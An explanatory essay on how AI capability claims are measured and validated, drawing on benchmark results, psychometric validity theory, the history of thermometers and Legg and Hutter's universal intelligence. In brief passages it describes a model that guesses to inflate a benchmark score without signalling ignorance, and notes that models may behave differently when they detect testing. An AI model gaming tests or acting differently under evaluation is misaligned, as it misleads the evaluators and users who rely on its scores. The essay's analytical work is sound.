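# Measuring AI capability without an outside standard of intelligence, and testing what developers claim

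## What a capability claim says

Companies that build artificial intelligence systems also publish most of the claims about what those systems can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for the model of that name, reports several dozen test results, compares the model with its rivals and calls it the world's most intelligent. An inspector can test a shop's scales with a certified kilogram weight, but there is no agreed, independent measure of intelligence to check a test result against. Checking these claims is also difficult because the company making them is usually selling the product.

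In this field, a model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its outputs fit a very large body of text and other examples, and further training rewards it for completing tasks. A language model produces text in reply to typed requests. With the right software, that text can include commands that run code or operate a browser, and people call the model and software together an agent. No one writes down in advance what a model will be able to do, so the developer (the company that builds it) and everyone else have to find out by testing.

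Most of this testing uses benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is often the percentage of tasks the model got right. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of abstract turn-based games maintained by the foundation ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things.

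To test a model, someone has to write the prompt that presents each task and decide which tools and how much memory the model gets and how many attempts count. The software that carries out these choices is called the harness. Elicitation is the wider effort to get a model's best performance, which may mean rewording prompts, adding tools, allowing more computation per problem or training the model further on similar tasks.

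### Five kinds of claim

A launch announcement usually mixes several kinds of claim, and they need quite different evidence.

The narrowest capability claim is a score. OpenAI reports that Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This describes a past result, which the model earned on a particular set of games, in a particular harness and at a particular setting. OpenAI notes under its tables that each score is the maximum at any level of effort, a setting for how much computation the model spends on a problem. It also warns that the tested versions may behave slightly differently from the ChatGPT that customers use. ARC Prize reports the same 99.9%, along with 62.7% for the same model in the harness it uses to compare all developers' models.

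Saying that a system *can* do something is a claim about tasks nobody has tried yet as well as those it has completed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days after the launch, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of them big enough to keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. The definition gives no success rate and doesn't specify how much human direction is allowed. The same post reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

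A comparison ranks models. OpenAI's launch tables compare Astra with Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Astra leads on most of the rows where a rival has a figure. But OpenAI's own table puts Astra behind three Claude models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, where Astra scores 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. This seems inconsistent with the claim "world's most intelligent". Comparisons also assume that every model was tested fairly. In late November 2026 the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Artificial Analysis ranked the newer Claude Fable 5.2 first at its maximum effort setting, but that one step down, at "xhigh", it tied with its rivals at 62.

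Claims about intelligence, or about artificial general intelligence (AGI), don't specify a list of tasks. AGI usually means a system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, but the exact definition varies with the speaker, so people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether a system is AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the quote in the headline came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at the end of a press briefing. Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, declined to call Astra AGI. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, uses a narrower definition, an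 AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and finds Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* adds that Brockman used the phrase while OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. That commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites independent researchers and benchmark creators who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's account suggests a different explanation, at least for ARC-AGI-3, because its two harnesses differed in how much earlier reasoning the model could keep.

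Finally, some claims concern what happens inside the developer. OpenAI's September post reported that coding agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In its November update, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Outsiders can buy access to a model and rerun a benchmark, but they cannot reproduce these measurements of OpenAI's internal work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that the activity figures do not independently establish faster scientific progress, and OpenAI concedes that such indicators are easier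 to gather than to interpret.

### From a score to intelligence

Several steps separate a score from a conclusion about intelligence, though readers of an announcement often skip them. Astra's 99.9% can illustrate these steps.

The raw observation is a record of a model's moves in some games. Treating it as evidence of skill at those games assumes that the scoring rule rewards that skill and that neither the games nor their solutions were in the model's training data. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data contamination, and benchmark makers often keep some of their questions private to prevent it.

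The next step is to infer performance on tasks outside the benchmark. Inference within the benchmark is ordinary statistics. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a system that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standardised set, from which one can predict a similar result on further questions from that set. The prediction holds for real tasks only if the test questions are a good proxy for them. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) goes further, arguing that success on a fixed family of tasks establishes only that the model solved the benchmark's own task, because the conditions that would separate general competence from task-specific optimisation never arise. To establish more, a test would have to distinguish the ability it targets from other ways of scoring highly.

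A model can also score higher without being more capable. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for, and gives the example of multiple-choice medical questions. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and each question has four options. If it says it doesn't know the rest, it scores 60%. If it guesses instead, it gets a quarter of the rest right on average and scores 70%. The guessing model knows no more medicine, and it is worse for a doctor to consult because it never signals that it doesn't know.

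Even a good proxy doesn't settle what "capability" means. Capability is what a model could do under suitable conditions, as distinct from its performance in one test. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance across structurally similar tasks. Under this definition, only consistent failure on similar items points to a weakness. A model may fail a single item by chance, because the question was ambiguous, or because the scoring software misread the answer.

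Repeated attempts can help distinguish occasional slips from consistent weaknesses. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI's figures, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol's failures had been random, with the same odds on every task and every attempt, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96% (1 − 0.441⁴). It reached only 68.7%, so most of its failures must have been on tasks that it failed four times in a row. Astra's failures look more like slips, because it solved almost every task within four attempts.

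So the right figure for describing a capability depends on how it will be used. A firm that wants to hand work to an agent cares about average performance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that someone who wants early warning needs best-case performance, because what a system can do today only under favourable conditions may soon be widespread.

Taking the last step, to intelligence, means assuming that the various capabilities reflect one underlying property, and that this property, rather than practice on similar material, explains the successes. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which evidence supports such an interpretation of a test. ARC Prize does not take this step. It regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that its own games have a tightly bounded format, with deterministic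 mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

When a model completes a task, we know it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call this a lower bound and argue that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper bound. Part of the reason is that a single success proves the model can do the task in some set-up, but proving that it cannot do the task in any set-up would require ruling out every prompt, tool, budget and round of further training that anyone might try. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled method for telling when elicitation has brought out a model's best performance.

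Their main example is from 2024 and uses CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold. In the first published test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. A research effort called Project Naptime then built a new harness, also called scaffolding, around the same model. With this harness, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts, so the original 5% was not the limit of what it could do.

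Effort settings can have a similar effect. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the setting at "none" it scored 35.2%, twice its score at "low", so a small increase in effort could lower the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that does not state the elicitation behind it is a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on certain agent tasks than differences between model versions.

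The lower bound also depends on how the model succeeded. A success demonstrates recall if the answers leaked into the training data, and it is partly a person's work if someone stepped in. *Open-World Evaluations* defends human help that removes obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or a crashed server, but the tester then has to report what the helper did so that readers can tell how much the model did itself. Similarly, when ARC Prize tested Astra with a code interpreter, it described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

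Failure can also be useful evidence. If skilled testers with ample time and money cannot get a model to do something, a less skilled person with fewer resources probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle for misuse, where testers only need to be better than the attackers, though they doubted that the evaluations of 2024 met that standard. They do not apply the argument to a system acting on its own against its developer's wishes, because such a system might use abilities that no human tester had found. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

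Whoever runs the test therefore has some room to choose the result. A developer advertising a model has reason to publish its best run, as OpenAI does when it lists the maximum score at any effort level. A developer that wants to show its model is too weak to be dangerous would gain from not trying hard to get a high score. With Astra, OpenAI instead tested the model's hacking skills without the usual safeguards and placed it at the top of its own risk scale for cybersecurity. Readers can't tell from a score alone how hard the tester tried, so they have to find out who has checked it and against what.

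## Whether a test can be checked without a second measure

A sceptic can turn the lack of a certified kilogram for intelligence into a short argument against every test of it:

1. To know that a test measures intelligence, someone has to compare it with an independent measure of intelligence.
2. No independent measure of intelligence exists.
3. So nobody can know that any test measures intelligence.

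The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The worry behind it is much older than language models. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) complained that people mistake intelligence tests for something like a foot rule because the tests give their results in numbers. Anyone who doubts a foot rule can compare it with the standard foot in Washington.

The second premise looks right for intelligence itself, since the obvious independent measures, IQ tests and expert opinion, would also need checking. But people use benchmarks to support more modest claims as well. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which one can observe directly, from a construct, which one can only infer. A system's accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook is a criterion, because anyone can give it the questions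 and count the correct answers. Mathematical reasoning is a construct. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, it is reasonable to expect that it will do well on the textbook too. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a much larger inference, since human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad problems reveal little about those. So the sceptical argument threatens only claims about constructs, which include the claim that a system is "the world's most intelligent model".

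The first premise is more doubtful. If it holds for intelligence tests, it should hold for every other instrument, including the first one built to measure any quantity. Early thermometers, for example, could not be checked against a reliable thermometer because nobody had one.

### The first thermometers

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructs the history of temperature measurement in his book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, explain the difficulty in four steps. We want to measure a quantity X, here temperature. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of liquid. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y). But to test whether f is right, we would need to know both Y and X, and X is what we were trying to find out. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement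 ("nomic" means "to do with laws").

Early thermometer makers could simply pick a rule, such as marking the liquid's level in freezing water as 0° and in boiling water as 100°, then dividing the space between into equal steps. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly, which cannot be true of every liquid. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50°, an alcohol thermometer reads 44° and a water thermometer reads 26°.

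In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle which thermometer fluid was most accurate by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature exactly halfway between. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so halfway was 40. Mercury came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. This test is the independent check the sceptic asks for only if warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, which rival theorists rejected. According to John Dalton's theory the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and according to René-Just Haüy's they were cooler. Deciding between the theories would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

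In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without deciding which showed the true temperature. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other in the same circumstances, a property called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When the air thermometer stood at 350°, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5° and one made of ordinary glass read 354°. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3° of each other, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) notes that this showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but not that it was correct.

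The method used almost no theory of heat, but it did rest on what Chang calls the principle of single value, the assumption that a real physical property has at most one value in a given situation. If several types of thermometer had each passed the test but disagreed with one another, or if every type had failed, Regnault could not have used the method to decide which type to trust.

Later progress came from repeated correction, which Chang calls epistemic iteration. People began with their own sense of hot and cold. They then built thermoscopes, devices that show which of two things is warmer but not by how much, and trusted them at first because they mostly agreed with the senses. That trust let people use thermoscopes to correct the senses, and they later used numbered thermometers to refine the thermoscopes. The NYU notes repeat Chang's comparison with scratched glasses, which are still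 good enough for their owner to see the scratches. Regnault similarly used mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, inside his air-thermometer apparatus. Chang thinks this was legitimate, partly because those thermometers only measured a small amount of air in thin tubes, where their errors hardly affected the result.

In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, gave temperature a theoretical definition that did not depend on any particular liquid or gas. He defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Nobody could build the ideal engine, so physicists had to use real gas thermometers and correct their readings. Finding the corrections also required thermometers, so they had to alternate between improving the readings and improving the corrections.

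According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, this sort of circle is harmless. Scientists could not say what temperature was without a way to measure it, or what counted as measuring it without some idea of what it was, so they refined their idea of temperature and their ways of measuring it together. The sceptic's first premise is therefore false as a general rule, because people came to know that thermometers measure temperature without starting from an independent measure.

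### What carries over to AI

Regnault's test is the easiest part to borrow because it needs only the instrument itself. A tester can run the same model twice, changing only conditions that ought not to matter, and see whether the scores agree. They sometimes disagree. For example, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on which of ARC Prize's two harnesses it ran in.

But it is harder to say what has gone wrong here than it was with mercury. Two thermometers in one bath measure the same temperature, whereas a model whose harness preserves more of its earlier reasoning is arguably a different system from the same model without that help. Both scores may then be right. Before applying the principle of single value, a tester has to decide whether the value belongs to the model alone or to the model together with its tools, memory and computing budget.

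Repeated correction may also work outside physics. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that it underlies tests of people's sense of smell. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, recommends the history of temperature to psychologists who wonder whether mental attributes are quantities at all. On his account, thermometers became distinguishable from thermoscopes only through Joseph Black's work around 1760. Benchmarks are perhaps still at the thermoscope stage. A score of 80% shows more success on the tasks than a score of 40%, but we would need further evidence to say that it shows twice as much of any ability.

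The comparison with temperature fails most clearly over theory. Thomson's definition tied temperature to physical laws, which let physicists calculate an instrument's error, but there is no accepted theory for calculating the error of a reasoning benchmark. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) likens AI evaluation to a wild west of practices that mostly can't be compared, with no general theory of measurement and little metrology, the science of maintaining instruments and standards.

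Intelligence may also be unsuited to a single scale. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference paper on measuring quality of life, accepts most of Chang's account but argues that the meaning of quality of life, unlike that of temperature, cannot be standardised. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt similarly think that poverty and social exclusion have too many aspects to fit on one scale without losing meaning. If intelligence is like poverty in this respect, better tests will give a fuller profile but never a single number.

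Finally, developers train models with popular benchmarks in mind, so a test can measure capability less well as more people use it. Regnault never had this problem with thermometers, because water boils the same way however many people use them. The problem could undo some of the gains from repeated correction.

The history of temperature therefore removes the sceptic's proof that nobody could ever validate an intelligence test. It gives no assurance that anyone has.

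### "Intelligence is what the tests test"

Another reply to the sceptic is to define intelligence by the test. In his 1923 article *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that measurable intelligence is simply what the tests of intelligence test. Under this definition, no second measure is needed, because there is nothing else for the test to match.

This would be a poor final answer. It resembles operationalism, the view that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the standard objections, which are that this view makes every procedure automatically reliable and creates a new concept for each procedure. ARC-AGI-3 and a medical exam would then define separate concepts of intelligence, and nobody could say that either test was a bad one.

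Boring meant the definition as a starting point, though. He called it narrow, regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word than "intelligence", and wanted to keep the definition only until observation allowed them to extend it. He already knew that people who repeat a test get about the same score, and that when the same group takes a different test, the differences between its members stay about the same. Most intelligence tests were batteries of smaller tests, and Boring noted that the parts of a battery usually correlated less well with each other than whole batteries did. His explanation was that each part draws on a special ability as well as a common factor, intelligence, and that the special abilities cancel out in the total. On this account, no test measures pure intelligence. He compared intelligence to power in physics, which can be demonstrated only through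 a machine that uses it.

The more recent paper *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) defends the slogan on different grounds. It starts from the mutualism model, in which separate mental abilities help one another develop, so they correlate even if no single general intelligence causes them all. If this model is right, general intelligence is an index, and an IQ score is just a weighted sum of answers. The choice between two such indices is then practical and depends mainly on how well each one predicts.

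The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index can be read in the same modest way, as a weighted summary of results on certain tests. Publishing such a summary does not require solving the problem of measuring intelligence. But customers who see "most intelligent" on a launch page will take the word in its ordinary sense, which Boring's definition does not support.

### Rival accounts of construct validity

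Psychologists have since tried to explain what would justify the broader reading of a test. In the classic answer, published in 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of lawful relations that tie it to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. A theory of reasoning might predict that people who reason well also have good working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), and that reasoning has little to do with emotional intelligence. Researchers can then test whether scores on tests of these abilities correlate as the theory predicts. Convergent analysis checks for the expected relationships, and discriminant analysis checks that scores for supposedly unrelated abilities are in fact unrelated.

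Cronbach and Meehl answer the sceptic's first premise by replacing the missing second measure of intelligence with many imperfect measures of other things and a theory of how they should be related.

Samuel Messick in 1989, and later Michael Kane, asked instead whether the evidence justifies the inferences that people draw from a score. Salaudeen and colleagues reason similarly in their Olympiad example, where the same result supports the claim about textbook questions but not the claim about human-level reasoning. This approach is useful in practice because people can still use a benchmark for something narrower even if they doubt that it tests reasoning. Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Denny Borsboom and other critics object that validity then covers so much that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it.

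Borsboom's own definition is the simplest. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid for temperature because a hotter bath makes the mercury rise. A reasoning benchmark would be valid only if reasoning ability were a real attribute of models and differences in it caused differences in their scores. Borsboom doesn't require a second measure either, but evidence that the attribute causes the scores may be just as hard to get.

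Researchers also dispute whether psychological attributes are quantities at all. Joel Michell accuses psychometricians, the specialists in psychological testing, of taking this for granted. Borsboom and his colleague Gideon Mellenbergh reply that their statistical models make predictions about patterns of answers, so the assumption can fail a test.

### Freiesleben's case for networks

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl offer the best framework for language models, partly because he sees problems with the alternatives. Borsboom's account requires reasoning to exist inside the model as a real attribute, and Freiesleben finds it unclear what that would mean. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition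 or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but in his view they have not yet found one for reasoning in general. Messick and Kane avoid this problem, but they give little guidance on what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them.

Freiesleben's procedure begins with the network. His example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities, which has three levels: narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a number sequence, solving logical syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. Researchers would then build a benchmark for each task and check that its questions are representative and that models have not already seen them. They would also check that the benchmark agrees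 with others for the same task and, where it stands in for a real-world skill, that it predicts that skill. A weighted average of the task scores would give a reasoning score. Finally, the researchers would score many models and check whether reasoning is related to working memory, emotional intelligence and other capabilities as the network predicts.

The oldest objection is Borsboom's, that correlations are not enough to validate a test, however large they are. Freiesleben answers that if there is a causal structure, correlations will be among its effects, so a test that lacks them is suspect. If there is no such structure, the correlations still partly justify using psychological words about models. This seems right but incomplete. The history of temperature offers some support, because agreement between weak methods can be valuable evidence. When Josiah Wedgwood proposed a scale for furnace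 temperatures based on the shrinking of clay, his critics relied on rival standards that were each, according to the NYU notes, as poorly established as his own. Their main strength was that they agreed with each other. That agreement was impressive because a cooling object and an expanding gas are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, whereas two benchmarks built from similar exam questions could easily share a flaw.

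Borsboom also doubts that a network can fix the meaning of a psychological term, since few such terms can be unambiguously identified by their relations to others. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have had to work with thin networks because putting the same people through many tests is difficult, whereas running one more benchmark on a model is easy. Running more benchmarks adds tests, but it helps less with the number of test-takers, because models trained on similar text by similar methods are hardly independent cases. This limits how much any correlation among benchmarks can prove.

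The most serious difficulty is that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people. Freiesleben chose it because readers will understand "reasoning" as they would if the word described a person, but he accepts that reasoning may relate differently to a language model's other abilities. He cites studies suggesting that a model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The theory predicts that the two go together, so either the benchmarks are bad or the theory does not fit language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since their design is still immature.

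If researchers can revise either the benchmark or the network whenever the two conflict, they can probably make them agree eventually, and the agreement will prove little. It would prove more if they published the expected correlations before collecting any scores. Freiesleben acknowledges that revising the network also changes what "reasoning" means. After enough changes, a benchmark might fit the network perfectly but no longer measure what a reader of the announcement understands by the word. His paper works through the example without testing any models, so we don't yet know how much revision would be necessary.

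### How often benchmark makers offer evidence

Whichever account is right, someone has to supply the evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often the makers of language-model benchmarks supply it. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model reduced them further to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445, each introducing a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each article.

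The figures are informative but imprecise. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its findings may not apply to launch announcements.

| What the article provided | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
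| Some evidence or argument for construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The definitions are weaker than the first row suggests. The reviewers judged 47.8% of them contested, meaning that the thing being measured has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. The 53.4% also reflects a loose standard, because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Nearly two-thirds of the articles lacked a comparison with similar benchmarks, which Cronbach and Meehl would probably care about most.

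Bean and colleagues also found that the questions came entirely from readily available datasets in 12.3% of cases, and partly from them in another 27.0%. Relying on such datasets can subtly distort a test. An exam that bans calculators, for example, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark that reuses its questions reveals little about how a model handles harder numbers.

Bean and colleagues work through the example of GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school maths word problems that follows many but not all of their recommendations. Its developers wrote the problems from scratch and stated clearly what the test contained. But a model needs reading comprehension and accurate arithmetic as well as reasoning to solve them, so a wrong answer may not be a failure of reasoning. Models also did markedly worse on a fresh set of similar questions, probably because the originals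 had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but that treating it as a test of logical reasoning needs more justification.

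## Definitions of intelligence that do not use people as the standard

Benchmark makers often test for something that has no agreed definition. Some researchers have tried to solve this problem for intelligence by defining it mathematically, so that one definition would apply to a person, an animal or a program. The best-known attempt is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It first defines intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, then expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

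### Universal intelligence

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. In each round the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because many agents lack language. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog, but can reward the dog for doing it.

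In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent should notice after a while and change its guess.

A definition of intelligence must also specify how much speed matters. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another earns an average of 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores, and 1.0 per round from then on. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter considered discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, but which agent counted as more intelligent would depend on the rate chosen. Instead they allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, which makes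 the value of speed part of each environment.

An agent's universal intelligence is then a weighted sum:

Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates that environment. The sum runs over every environment a program can generate. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

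As an invented example, suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. If the shortest programs have lengths of 1 and 3 bits, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8:

- A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475.
- B scores 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.25.

Nobody can calculate the real score. There are infinitely many environments, and no general method finds K for all of them. The length of any program that generates an environment is an upper limit on its K, and finding a shorter program lowers that limit. But some shorter candidates run for ever, and no procedure can identify all of them in advance, so a tester may never know whether the limit will fall again. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) points out that no computable estimate of K stays within a fixed margin of the true value. *An Approximation of the Universal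 Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the definition "only asymptotically computable", meaning a computer could approach the score for ever without finishing, so a practical test has to use an approximation.

The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter defend them with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects this use of the razor. The objection has some force, because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, and it's not obvious why it should also make success in simple environments more important. Under these weights, an agent's score rises far more for perfect play at noughts and crosses than for running a hospital perfectly,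 because a program that simulates a hospital would be enormously longer. The weights do have to shrink so that the sum over infinitely many environments stays finite, but many other weightings would also achieve that.

### Dependence on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so an environment's K can change with the reference machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs. Suppose that in the invented example a second machine has a built-in command for B's better environment but not for A's, so that the two lengths swap. A then scores 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.2125 and B scores 0.3 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4375, so B now ranks as more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

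The choice of machine matters much less in some other uses of K. The invariance theorem shows that switching machines changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which Legg and Hutter build, similarly gives simple hypotheses more weight. A predictor based on it makes a limited number of errors on a sequence that follows a computable rule, and switching machines changes that limit only by a constant. In an intelligence score, however, K is an exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

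Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how severe this problem can be. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined earlier. AIXI weights every computable environment by its simplicity and takes the actions that earn the most expected reward under those weights. It therefore has the highest possible universal intelligence if the agent and the person scoring it use the same reference machine.

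To break this result, Leike and Hutter take any behaviour that a program can follow, even one as simple and useless as always pressing the left button. They construct a reference machine that puts a huge weight on one environment, which behaves normally while the agent presses left but stops all rewards for ever once the agent does anything else. An AIXI built on this machine starts nearly certain that doing anything else leads to this permanent loss of reward, which the paper calls "hell". Pressing left never provides evidence against this belief, because the environment looks exactly like a normal one until the agent does something else. So AIXI keeps pressing left unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

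This AIXI scores about as badly on an ordinary machine as an agent that can only press left, but the left-pressing agent scores close to the maximum on the strange machine. Leike and Hutter prove that, with a suitable change of machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable behaviour can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter co-proposed the definition.

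They also find a machine on which all agents get the same score if only a fixed number of rounds counts. This machine scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way and weights each scrambling equally, so the agent's actions don't affect its average score.

Theorists could perhaps ban these machines as absurd and use a natural one. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machine that produces ties unnatural, since all its programs are longer than the agent's lifetime in rounds. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers accepting only machines that need a short translation program to or from some trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose the trusted machine.

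The choice of programming language might matter less in practice if several ordinary languages ranked the same agents in the same order. A tester could check this, much as Regnault compared thermometers without knowing the true temperature. But people designed all of those languages to make the things they care about easy to express, so the comparison would still have a human element.

Another reply is to improve AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that better exploration can reduce the damage from a bad starting belief. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more likely ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would sometimes try the other buttons. But this changes the agent, and the score still depends on the machine as much as before.

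Finally, one can accept that scores depend on the machine and choose one by convention. Leike and Hutter think AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, within a theory that is relative to the choice of machine. If everyone agreed on a machine in advance, scores would at least be comparable, but calling the highest scorer "the most intelligent" without naming the machine would still be misleading.

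### Generality as an alternative

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend measuring generality instead of intelligence. They observe that the models with the best scores on ARC-AGI puzzles are not always the ones whose answers people prefer. Generality, in its basic form, is a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution. Measuring it doesn't require program lengths or the assumption that a single inner property explains the results. But someone has to choose the distribution, and that choice affects how models rank, much as the choice of reference machine does. A firm that mostly needs code could reasonably choose a different distribution from one that mostly needs translations.

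Dhar and colleagues add that an average leaves out too much, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones. They therefore plot success against difficulty and calculate how widely a model's successes are spread along the difficulty scale. They consider a model more general when this spread is smaller.

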